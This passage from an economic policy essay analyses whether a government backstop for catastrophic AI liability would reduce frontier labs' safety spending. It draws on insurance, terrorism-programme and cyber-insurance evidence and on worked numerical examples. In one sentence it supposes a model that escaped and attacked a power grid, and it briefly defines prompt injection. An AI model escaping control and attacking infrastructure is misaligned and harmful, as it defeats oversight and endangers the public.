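The judgment-proof argument depends on how much money labs have, and some now have a lot. Trout asked whether developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout found it extremely unlikely that this would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't pay. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if investors were willing to put in more money. The result surprised Trout, whose 2024 papers had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem.

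Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, so a $20 billion liability would have equalled a third of that. On its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The same liability would now be little more than 1% of its value, and even the $100 billion catastrophe that Trout and colleagues consider would be less than 6%. In 2024, Trout expected a $200 billion cap to reduce care only slightly, but that cap would now be far below the company's market value.

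On these figures, Anthropic has a lot to lose from liability, and a backstop that started at $2 billion would remove most of that potential loss. But a company can't pay victims with its market value. It needs cash, or investors and lenders who will supply it because they expect future profits. According to Trout, most of the assets of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic were intangible in 2025. A disaster could drive away the customers and staff who make those assets valuable. If Anthropic lost more than about 94% of its value, it would be worth less than $100 billion.

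If a lab's value collapsed, its owners would also lose money before any court awarded damages. The table below shows how this changes the effect of a backstop for a hypothetical company worth $1.75 trillion that has no private insurance and causes $100 billion of damage. The government pays all damages above $2 billion and charges nothing for this.

| Company's value after the accident, before damages | Owners' loss without a backstop | Owners' loss with a backstop | Reduction in owners' loss |
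|---|---|---|---|
| $1,575 billion (down 10%) | $275 billion | $177 billion | 36% |
| $875 billion (down 50%) | $975 billion | $877 billion | 10% |
| $50 billion (down 97%) | $1,750 billion | $1,702 billion | 3% |

If an accident destroys nearly all the company's value, the backstop hardly changes what its owners stand to lose. They still have a huge incentive to prevent the accident, but very little of it comes from having to pay damages. If the company keeps most of its value, it could have paid the victims in full without the backstop, and the backstop removes more than a third of the owners' incentive.

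Which case is more realistic depends on the accident. A lab might lose nearly everything if everyone knew its model had escaped and attacked a power grid, but much less if the harm came through thousands of customers' systems and courts spent years dividing the blame.

Even an enormous potential loss may not make a struggling company careful. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which owners who go bankrupt lose their future profits as well as their current assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the threat of losing those profits can lead owners to take more care than society would want. If they are more likely to fail by running out of money, they cut back on care to survive. Trout thinks many AI startups are in the second situation, because their most pressing fear is probably falling behind competitors.

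The two main arguments that a backstop would change little also conflict with each other. One is that labs already fear ruin after a disaster, and the other is that they already expect a rescue. Trout notes that a regulatory backlash and a bailout exclude each other to some extent, so the more a lab expects one, the less it should expect the other. Both could still happen if a government kept a lab's models running because hospitals and the armed forces depended on them, but let the lab's shareholders lose everything. The lab would then be too big to fail, but its owners would have as much reason as ever to prevent the accident.

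## The case that a backstop could increase safety spending

Supporters of a backstop argue that it would lead labs to spend more on safety. If the government promised to pay the losses that private insurers refuse to carry, insurers would know the most they could lose and would start selling labs large policies. To protect their own money, they would inspect the labs and charge careless ones more. In return for its promise, the government would collect premiums and impose safety duties.

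### Why insurers might need the government first

Trout talked to insurers and concluded that a few might cover a frontier lab for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of roughly 6–10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million.

Terrorism insurance is an example of a backstop bringing insurers back into a market. After the September 11 attacks, Trout and colleagues write, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Airlines and property developers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, so planes stayed on the ground and major building projects stopped. The federal backstop of 2002 gave insurers the confidence to return and to carry more of the risk than they would have without it. But Trout and colleagues also call the programme "a straight subsidy"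 and cite evidence that it created moral hazard.

More private insurance therefore doesn't guarantee more care. The table shows what a lab would save each year by adopting the safety measure discussed earlier, which cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It compares a lab that has no insurance with one covered by the tower described earlier, in which the lab pays the first $100 million, private insurers pay the next $1.9 billion and the government pays the rest. Any government charge is the same for every lab.

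| What the lab could pay from its own money | Saving with no insurance | Saving if insurers ignore its care | Saving if insurers fully reward its care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| $5 billion or more | $50 million | $1 million | $20 million |

The backstop quadruples the poorest lab's financial incentive to be careful if premiums depend on how careful it is, and cuts that incentive by four-fifths if they don't. For the lab to keep its original incentive, insurers would have to pass on, through lower premiums, a little over a fifth of what they save when it takes more care. But labs with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, so the arrangement works for them only if the law requires them to buy it.

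A backstop gives the richest labs less reason to be careful even if insurers price risk perfectly, unless the government's charge also reflects risk. By market value, Anthropic and Google's parent company are among these labs.

Supporters can reply that the table assumes labs weigh a remote catastrophe correctly. Trout doubts that they do, citing overconfident founders and managers who hold their posts for only a few years. A manager may ignore an accident that will probably never happen, but would still have to pay a premium every year. The argument is plausible, but Trout does not estimate the size of the effect.

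### Three proposals, layer by layer

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposed a three-layer system for frontier models. The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues sketches another such system, with proportions it labels illustrative. CSIS recommended a third system in September 2026, modelled on the American nuclear scheme.

| | Stetler | Trout and colleagues | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Compulsory for frontier developers | Pays the first losses | Pays the first losses |
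| Industry's shared layer | A pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe | Possibly a mutual for catastrophes | A pool funded by charges after a disaster |
| Government | Reinsures rare, extreme losses | Pays losses beyond the private layers | Pays only above the industry's money |
| Conditions | Eligibility criteria that can change over time | Possible premiums, security rules and transparency rules | Incident data should come first |

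Among the industry layers, Stetler's pool would cover frequent losses, which could produce data quickly. A mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, would make labs share the cost of each other's worst accidents. Each lab would then have a direct financial reason to object if a competitor were careless.

The size of loss at which the government starts paying also matters. Trout and colleagues think private markets could strain to cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, and they treat losses above roughly $50 billion as mostly more than those markets can cover. If the government started paying at that level, it would pay nothing for a $5 billion accident.

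According to CSIS, that report sketches a scheme with about $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Those figures are close to the layers of the existing nuclear scheme, which Trout and colleagues describe only as a precedent. Neither proposal should be taken as a calculation of the right amounts for AI.

Some of the people behind these proposals would gain from them. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and the other contributors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A backstop could spare insurers and labs their largest losses. The contributors' warning about the terrorism programme runs against that interest, which makes it more credible. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper, developed the idea behind one of the paper's four recommendations, which is to license independent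 bodies to verify AI systems.

The proposals also differ on timing. CSIS says that a backstop created before loss data exist would be "authorized in the dark". It first wants a national incident database, with voluntary reports of routine failures and compulsory reports of severe ones. It also wants a list of the AI losses that insurers now exclude, since Congress can't otherwise know what needs a backstop. The law would then have to define exactly which events the backstop covers. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war let them refuse about $1.4 billion in claims from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute was settled in January 2024.

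Waiting to create a backstop also carries risks. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster would make insurers withdraw suddenly, as they did in 2001, and that the resulting slowdown would do far more economic damage than the disaster itself. They estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, with only $56 billion of that from direct loss of life and property. Political obstacles may delay a backstop anyway. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a government backstop as the arrangement with the most capacity for extreme losses but the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

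Waiting for data may also not be enough. Reports of wrong refunds and deleted databases would help insurers price ordinary policies, but insurers may learn little from them about a loss a thousand times larger.

According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and customers know far more about their own AI than insurers can find out. A government backstop would address only the first problem. If insurers entered the market without solving the other two, they could not reward careful labs.

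### When insurance makes customers more careful

Trout sets out a general way to judge whether insurance reduces harm. Insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses increase the company's care by more than moral hazard reduces it. Insurance can improve matters only if the company was taking too little care to begin with.

Scholars have long disagreed about how often *r* dominates. Trout traces the optimistic view to the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, who in 2012 compared insurers to regulators. Insurers study how accidents happen, inspect customers, write safety codes and refuse to cover companies that ignore them. An insurer has a reason to reduce risk even though it makes its living from it, because once it has fixed the year's premium, it keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents.

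Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. One of their objections, as Trout reports it, is that competition gives insurers little reason to invest in their customers' safety. An insurer may pay engineers to make a customer safer, only for a rival that paid for none of the work to take the customer the next year with a lower premium. Critics also point to insurers that underprice risk to win business, or that help customers meet requirements only on paper and hide damaging information.

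There is evidence that insurance can make people less careful and evidence that it can make them more careful. One study that Trout cites found strong signs that the spread of car insurance made drivers less careful. Another found that American drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer. For pollution, the effect seems to depend on the size of the accident. Insurance against small, frequent releases has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. The pollution evidence favours the catastrophe layers of the AI proposals over Stetler's pool for recurring losses.

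Trout uses such cases to identify the conditions in which insurers do most to prevent losses. Insurers pay far more attention to a few large customers than to thousands of small ones, because each inspection of a large customer protects more money. People in insurance told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate scrutiny. A single insurer for an entire industry would also avoid the problem Abraham and Schwarcz describe, since no rival could take its customers. Mutuals have the best record, partly because their members keep the savings from safety and monitor one another.

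Clear and strict liability also matters. An insurer can reduce its claims by preventing harm or by helping customers avoid blame for it, and it tends to choose whichever is cheaper. For example, some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused on teaching them how to avoid lawsuits. This problem gets worse if one insurer covers the whole industry and victims have to prove negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its competitors, so the insurer might oppose safety research that would raise the standard for everyone. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it wasn't negligent, so prevention becomes the better investment.

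Frontier AI could meet many of these conditions, but Trout does not expect it to do so unaided. Trout proposes a law requiring a handful of frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude. A lab could not use a captive (an insurer it owns) that covered only the lab itself, because the captive would overlook the same risks as the lab. At 6–10% of the maximum payout, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year, which Trout thinks the major labs could afford.

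Trout would encourage the labs to form a mutual and threaten them with a costlier alternative, an association through which the government forces ordinary insurers to jointly cover the labs. The threat might be necessary because joining a mutual would require each lab to reveal its safety problems to an insurer partly owned by its competitors.

Trout argues that requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of general cover would, by contrast, achieve little, because insurers would compete for the business, keep their policies cheap and wait to learn about the risk from claims.

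Trout's mandate contains no government backstop. This weakens the case for one, because compulsory insurance might provide much of the extra monitoring without public money. A backstop would still help if insurers and labs could not raise $2 billion of cover for each developer, or if the government wanted them to insure far more than that. Trout leaves the design of backstops to further research and warns that a poor design would create severe moral hazard.

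Some critics worry that governments that leave AI safety to insurers will never develop their own expertise. Trout responds that private standards have sometimes led to public ones, as when American car insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags. In an earlier paper, Trout said that insurers could not fully replace regulation.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance, the longest trial of insurance as a regulator of digital risk, has had discouraging results. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts University, studied it in 2025 for lessons about AI. By CSIS's account, they concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, required little of customers and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals.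 According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information after an attack. This lowered the customer's liability but increased the risk of further harm.

Trout's reply begins with the insurers' finances. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. In 2017, NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to its earlier level.

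These figures show that insurers made money, not that they made their customers safer. By Trout's standard, a ratio below 40% suggests that they charged too much. Trout concedes that the totals are weak evidence of whether insurers priced individual customers accurately, and that policies excluded many catastrophes.

A better reply is that insurers can require a precaution even when they can't price it. Cyber insurers have made customers use multi-factor authentication, which involves a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads.

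CSIS accepts the sceptics' account of how cyber insurance failed, but attributes the failure to insurers having no reliable way to see inside customers' systems, no shared record of incidents and no common standards to audit against. Schwarcz and Wolff themselves want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents. If CSIS is right, AI insurers could do better once they have that access, data and standards. A backstop created before then could repeat the failures of cyber insurance, with taxpayers covering the largest losses.

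Frontier labs might be easier to supervise than the thousands of businesses that buy cyber cover, because there are so few of them. But their most dangerous models are hard for outsiders to examine. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated benchmarks had left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the government give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models can assist with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. No private company could provide these scores. Insurers could then charge more for a model that performed badly. This is one of the few parts of the exchange that would directly help insurers tell a careful lab from a careless one.

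### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Trout finds that insurers price catastrophes reasonably well if they know the danger exists, even when they can't measure it precisely. Life insurers had long modelled epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered business interruption lost heavily because they hadn't recognised that a pandemic could affect them.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that the American terrorism insurance programme already makes insurers think about such disasters. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate how much of the losses they would pay and how much the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants,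 total losses exceeded $240 billion.

Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to run the same exercise for AI. Public authority seems to increase participation. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, the first year most were required to, while 57 firms joined a comparable exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The exercise is also cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

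However, the exercise estimates what a given disaster would cost. An insurer trying to reward a careful lab also needs to know how likely the disaster is and how much the lab's safeguards reduce that chance. The exercise also does not depend on a backstop, because a government could require insurers to take part without promising to pay anything.

Carpenter and colleagues also argue that the terrorism programme does not make insurers careless. Insurers must pay a deductible that rises with their premium income, then a share of the losses above it. After smaller disasters, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance. The deductible leaves insurers with money at stake, but the surcharges do less to encourage care because they fall on later buyers of insurance, however careful those buyers have been.

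### A market that might form anyway

Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI risks can be insured would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop as the cyber insurance market did. If they are right, a backstop is unnecessary and might displace private capital that would have entered the market anyway. CSIS concedes that insurers including CFC and Coalition have begun selling AI cover without federal help, although the amounts are small.

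CSIS replies that better incident data and independent checks would help the market develop years sooner, whichever side is right. It adds that an unneeded backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". That is true only of the treasury's direct spending. Even if no disaster occurs, a guarantee can change behaviour from the day the government announces it. Insurers might, for example, buy less private reinsurance or inspect labs less thoroughly.

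Abraham and Sharkey's evidence is also strongest for ordinary losses. Brokers told Trout that existing policies would probably cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. The history of cyber insurance is less reassuring about catastrophes. That market took about 20 years to mature, and most of its policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, despite clear demand for more cover.

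## How does the effect depend on which losses are covered?

A backstop that pays only for losses beyond what a lab could pay itself has little effect on the lab's incentive to invest in safety, but one that starts paying at much lower losses can weaken that incentive. Critics and defenders of a backstop can therefore both be right if they have different designs in mind. A hypothetical example illustrates how large the difference could be and how far premiums or shared losses could reduce it.

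### How much the lab would spend

Suppose a lab could cause a disaster costing $500 billion. Trout and colleagues warn of direct losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The chance of the disaster is 2% a year if the lab spends nothing on safety, and 2% × *e*^(−*x*) if it spends *x* billion dollars a year, where *e* is about 2.718. The first billion cuts the chance to 0.74% and the second to 0.27%, so each additional billion reduces it by less. The lab can pay at most $300 billion, and it is liable whether or not it was negligent.

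The economist Charles Jones uses a curve of the same shape for the risk that AI causes human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He also includes a portion of the risk that no amount of spending removes. The simpler version here omits it.

Let *B* be the part of the loss that the lab bears, in billions of dollars. The lab chooses *x* to minimise its expected yearly cost:

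*x* + 0.02 × *e*^(−*x*) × *B*

In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) likewise assumes that the injurer bears a loss equal to the harm or to everything it owns, whichever is smaller.

An extra dollar of safety spending saves the lab 0.02 × *e*^(−*x*) × *B* dollars. The lab keeps spending until that saving falls to one dollar, at *x* = ln(0.02*B*), where the chance of a disaster is 1/*B*. If *B* is $50 billion or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the lab spends nothing.

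In the table, the cost to society is the lab's safety spending plus the average yearly harm.

| Arrangement | Loss the lab bears, *B* ($bn) | Safety spending ($bn a year) | Yearly chance of disaster | Cost to society ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab bears the full cost | 500 | 2.30 | 0.20% | 3.30 |
| No backstop | 300 | 1.79 | 0.33% | 3.46 |
| Free backstop above $300bn | 300 | 1.79 | 0.33% | 3.46 |
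| Free backstop above $50bn | 50 | 0 | 2.00% | 10.00 |
| Backstop above $50bn, lab pays 20% of the excess | 140 | 1.03 | 0.71% | 4.60 |
| Backstop above $50bn, four labs split the excess equally afterwards | 162.5 | 1.18 | 0.62% | 4.26 |
| Backstop above $50bn, premium fully tracks risk | 500 | 2.30 | 0.20% | 3.30 |

Without a backstop, the lab spends about $0.5 billion a year less than it should, because it can't pay for the whole disaster. This costs society about $0.16 billion a year. A free backstop that covers losses above $50 billion makes the disaster six times as likely and nearly triples the cost to society.

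The spending figures are at least plausible as a share of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The highest share in the table, which occurs when the lab pays 20% of the excess, is just below that limit.

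The estimate of zero spending is less reliable, because it depends on how well safety spending works. If each dollar were twice as effective, a lab with a backstop and $50 billion at stake would spend $0.35 billion a year on safety, and the chance of a disaster would be 1%. Without the backstop the chance would be 0.17%, so the backstop would still make a disaster about six times as likely. That factor would be smaller if some of the risk were beyond the lab's control. Jones's baseline assumption is that no amount of spending can remove half of extinction risk. If the same were true of the original 2% chance of disaster, the backstop would raise the chance from 1.33% to 2%.

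### Where the government starts to pay

The attachment point matters so much because it sets the most the lab can lose when the backstop is free. The next table keeps the disaster at $500 billion and varies only the attachment point.

| Government pays losses above | Safety spending ($bn a year) | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | 0 | 2.00% |
| $100bn | 0.69 | 1.00% |
| $200bn | 1.39 | 0.50% |
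| $300bn or more | 1.79 | 0.33% |

Each doubling of the attachment point halves the chance of a disaster, until the attachment point reaches $300 billion, the most the lab can pay. Raising it further makes no difference to the lab, which would lose everything either way.

Shavell points out that paying for insurance leaves the buyer with slightly less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has $170,000 at stake. This effect is tiny for the lab. A fair flat charge for cover above $300 billion would be about $0.67 billion a year and would reduce safety spending by only about $2 million.

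The right attachment point therefore depends on the lab's wealth. Setting it at $50 billion removes five-sixths of what the lab in the example has to lose, but nothing from a start-up that could pay only $50 billion anyway. Setting it at $300 billion would suit the richer lab, but if the start-up caused the disaster, neither it nor the government would cover $250 billion of the victims' losses. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a small part of that gap.

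In the example, a private insurer could bear some of the first $50 billion without reducing the lab's care, but only if the lab's premium fully reflected its risk. If the insurer charged every lab the same premium, *B* would be even lower than $50 billion.

A fixed threshold can also become too low as a lab grows. If the lab became able to pay the whole $500 billion, a free backstop above $300 billion would no longer be harmless, because it would reduce *B* from 500 to 300.

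### Making the labs share the excess

A government could keep the attachment point at $50 billion and make the lab pay part of the loss above it. If the lab pays 20% of the remaining $450 billion, it bears $90 billion more, or $140 billion in all. This raises safety spending to $1.03 billion a year, more than half of what it was without a backstop.

The lab would be as careful as it was without a backstop only if it had to pay 56% of the excess, which would bring its total payment to $300 billion, everything it has. Sharing the loss can't make the lab more careful than that, because it can't pay more than it has.

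Another option is a retrospective premium, which the government collects from the whole industry after a disaster. If four labs split the $450 billion equally, each would owe $112.5 billion. The lab that caused the disaster would also pay the first $50 billion, for a total of $162.5 billion. With ten labs, its total would be $95 billion, and it would spend $0.64 billion a year on safety.

The rest of the bill goes to labs that had no part in the disaster. With four labs, the other three would pay $337.5 billion between them, so they would have good reason to inspect the fourth and object to what it was doing. If they could make it weigh their losses as well as its own, it would act as though it bore the full $500 billion and would spend $2.30 billion a year. Trout and colleagues expect this kind of effect from making the industry share any liability that would bankrupt one company. Its strength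 would depend on how much labs could find out about one another and how far they could act on what they found.

### How closely the premium must follow risk

A premium can give a lab an incentive to invest in safety that sharing the loss can't, because the lab pays it every year in amounts it can afford. This works only if the premium depends on how careful the lab is.

If the lab owes the government $1 billion a year whatever it does, its best choice of *x* stays the same. Trout distinguishes the level of a premium from its slope, which is how much the premium changes with the lab's care. An insurer can charge too much or too little overall and still reward care correctly, as long as the slope is right.

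Let *s* be the share of each change in the government's expected loss that shows up in the lab's premium. The lab bears $50 billion directly and *s* × $450 billion through the premium. For it to be as careful as it was without a backstop, these must add up to $300 billion:

50 + 450*s* = 300, so *s* = 250/450, or about 56%.

Suppose the lab cuts corners, which doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.33% to 0.67% and the government's expected yearly loss from $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Unless the lab's premium rises by at least $0.83 billion, the backstop makes cutting corners cheaper than it was before. If the premium rises by more than that, the backstop makes the lab more careful.

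The 56% doesn't depend on the 2% starting risk or on how well safety spending works. The lab makes the same choice whenever *B* is the same, so only three amounts matter: the retention, the size of the disaster and what the lab could pay. For a disaster at least as large as the lab's means, the break-even share is:

(what the lab could pay − its retention) ÷ (size of disaster − its retention)

A higher attachment point makes the government's pricing task easier. The required share falls to 50% if the government starts paying at $100 billion, to 33% at $200 billion and to zero at $300 billion. The record of public insurance gives some reason to doubt that any government could meet these standards.

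The lab would not choose to buy the perfectly priced cover, because its total expected cost would rise from $2.79 billion to $3.30 billion a year. It would be paying for harm that victims would otherwise bear. The government would have to make the cover compulsory or cut its price by at least $0.51 billion a year.

If the discount did not depend on how careful the lab was, it would not reduce safety spending. Taxpayers would lose an average of $0.51 billion a year, but victims would no longer bear $0.67 billion a year of harm that the lab couldn't pay for. A subsidised backstop can therefore make a lab safer if the subsidy doesn't shrink when the lab takes more care.

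### A smaller disaster, or one that ruins the business

The case for a backstop is weaker if the disaster costs $200 billion. The lab can pay for all of it, so without a backstop it already spends the right amount on safety, $1.39 billion a year. A free backstop above $50 billion cuts this to zero, and a perfect premium only restores it to $1.39 billion. The break-even share is therefore 100%, and any premium that understates the reward for care makes the lab less careful than it would be without a backstop.

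A real backstop would cover disasters of many sizes. If the disaster were equally likely to cost $200 billion or $500 billion, the premium would have to reflect two-thirds of each change in the government's expected loss to match the lab's existing care. The required share becomes very small for much larger disasters. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States. For an AI disaster of that size, the premium would have to reflect only 2.5% of each change. But matching existing care is a low standard, because the lab would still be spending only $1.79 billion a year on a risk that justified $5.30 billion.

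The lab may also have losses that no insurance repays. Suppose the disaster drives away customers and costs it $100 billion in future business. With a free backstop above $50 billion, the lab has $150 billion to lose, so it spends $1.10 billion a year on safety instead of nothing. The chance of a disaster is 0.67%, a third of what it would be if the lab had only its $50 billion retention to lose.

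How much care the backstop removes depends on whether losing $100 billion of business reduces what the lab can pay. If the lab loses the business on top of the $300 billion it can pay, it would have spent $2.08 billion a year without a backstop, and the break-even share is still 56%. If losing the business leaves it able to pay only $200 billion, its total loss without a backstop is still $300 billion, but the break-even share falls to a third. Pricing can therefore be less accurate and still keep a lab as careful as it was before the backstop if the lab's value depends heavily on its reputation.

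### Races, guesses and shared research

The example has one lab, which knows the risk and loses nothing by slowing down. Labs in a race may lose ground to rivals when they spend on safety. If each dollar of safety spending cost a lab another dollar in this way, it would spend $1.10 billion a year without a backstop, instead of $1.79 billion. Even a perfect premium would raise this only to $1.61 billion.

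Trout draws a similar conclusion from the economics of competition. A lab that pays a fair premium still faces the same trade-off between safety and speed, so an insurer that wants to change the outcome has to require precautions or fund safety research itself.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other businesses, which bear costs when the model is unsafe. Competition between those businesses generally leads the company to invest more in safety, and it can recover the cost through higher access fees. However, the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the risks a backstop would cover.

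Nobody knows the true starting risk either. In simulations, Jones draws the chance of extinction from between zero and 2%. In the example, a lab that believes its starting risk is below 1 in 300 a year spends nothing on safety even without a backstop, so a backstop can't make it less careful. A premium could make it more careful, because the premium depends on the government's estimate of the risk. A lab that believed the starting risk was 0.5% would spend $0.41 billion a year without a backstop, but $2.22 billion with a premium based on a 2% risk. If the lab's estimate was correct, much of the extra money would be wasted.

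Safety research can also protect rivals that didn't pay for it. An Institute for Law & AI publication compares this to fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but only an insurer that covers the whole street has a financial reason to count that benefit.

Suppose each of four labs could cause its own $500 billion disaster, and any safety research protects all four equally. Ideally, the industry would spend $3.69 billion a year on this research. Without a backstop, the labs would spend only $1.79 billion in total, because each would stop once another dollar of spending reduced its own expected losses by less than a dollar. Perfect individual premiums would raise the total to $2.30 billion. The retrospective premium would raise it by the same amount here, since each lab would pay part of the bill for any of the four disasters. Trout's proposal to use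 the fees for government cover to match labs' contributions to shared research would close more of the gap.

The example also leaves out spending that makes a disaster smaller without making it less likely. A reliable shutdown system might reduce the loss from $500 billion to $200 billion. This would save the lab $100 billion without a backstop, but nothing if the government paid for everything above $50 billion. A system that reduced the loss only to $350 billion would save the lab nothing even without a backstop, because the lab would still lose its whole $300 billion.

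The threat of damages can't deter a lab from risking a disaster that would leave nobody able to pay them. A yearly premium could still make the lab more careful, because the government would collect it before any disaster. Trout accepts that the premium for such risks is really a tax on danger.

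## Do public guarantees reduce private monitoring?

Evidence from terrorism insurance and bank guarantees suggests that private firms monitor risk less carefully when a government takes over part of the loss. American insurers with free federal reinsurance for terrorism appear to have spread their risks less carefully, and German savings banks became stricter lenders after they lost a public guarantee. Few private firms monitor frontier labs closely today, so an AI backstop would mostly affect monitoring that has yet to develop.

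### How the American terrorism programme works

Before 11 September 2001, American commercial policies generally covered terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and reinsurers repaid about two-thirds of it. Both then began to exclude terrorism, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. It works in seven steps:

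1. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. The Act does not set the price, and customers can refuse the cover.
2. After an attack, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism. The attackers must have been trying to coerce the American public or government, and the insured losses must reach $5 million.
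3. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million that year.
4. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance that the programme covers.
5. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
6. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, the government pays no more. Neither do insurers that have met their deductibles, so policyholders bear the rest.
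7. In later years, the Treasury recovers some or all of its spending through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the government has never certified an attack or paid a claim, so the later steps remain untested.

Suppose an insurer collects $5 billion a year in the relevant premiums and loses $6 billion in an attack. It pays a $1 billion deductible and 20% of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion. The government pays $4 billion.

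The surcharge depends on a benchmark that the Treasury recalculates every year from insurers' combined deductibles. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion, or the total insured loss if that is smaller. If insurers pay less than the benchmark, the Treasury must collect 140% of the shortfall. If an attack caused $30 billion in insured losses and the government paid $12 billion, the Treasury would have to collect $16.8 billion. If insured losses were $100 billion and the government paid half, the shortfall would be $8.7 billion, and the Treasury would have to collect just $12.2 billion of the $50 billion it had spent. It could collect more, but only through a surcharge of up to 3%, so taxpayers are most exposed to the largest attacks.

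The surcharge falls on all insurers' commercial customers, including those who never bought terrorism cover. The relevant premiums totalled $327 billion in 2025, so the insurer in the example has about 1.5% of the market. If the surcharge were the same everywhere, its customers would repay roughly $260 million of the $4 billion it had received after the $30 billion attack. The industry as a whole pays for its cover afterwards, but if one insurer took on too much risk in one place, its competitors' customers would repay most of the money it received.

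### A three-year programme that has lasted 24 years

Congress meant the terrorism insurance programme to give insurers three years to gather data and build up their own capacity. It has since extended the programme four times, most recently to the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend it through 2034, according to the National Association of Realtors' *House Passes 7 Year Terrorism Insurance Extension* (2026). The bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million.

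The Senate passed its own extension of the federal terrorism insurance backstop to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House and Senate bills differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so the chambers still had to agree on a single text.

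This history supports the worry that a cheap backstop tends to become permanent, though governments may find it easier to shrink one than to end it. The Congressional Research Service sees "little apparent success" in developing a long-term private replacement, but Congress has made insurers carry more of the risk. A 2015 law gradually doubled the $100 million trigger and cut the government's share of losses from 85% to 80%. The Treasury says it has seen no market disruption from the 2015 changes. Deductibles also rise with premiums, so the benchmark for the surcharge grew from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026 without any new law.

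### Insurers spread their risks less

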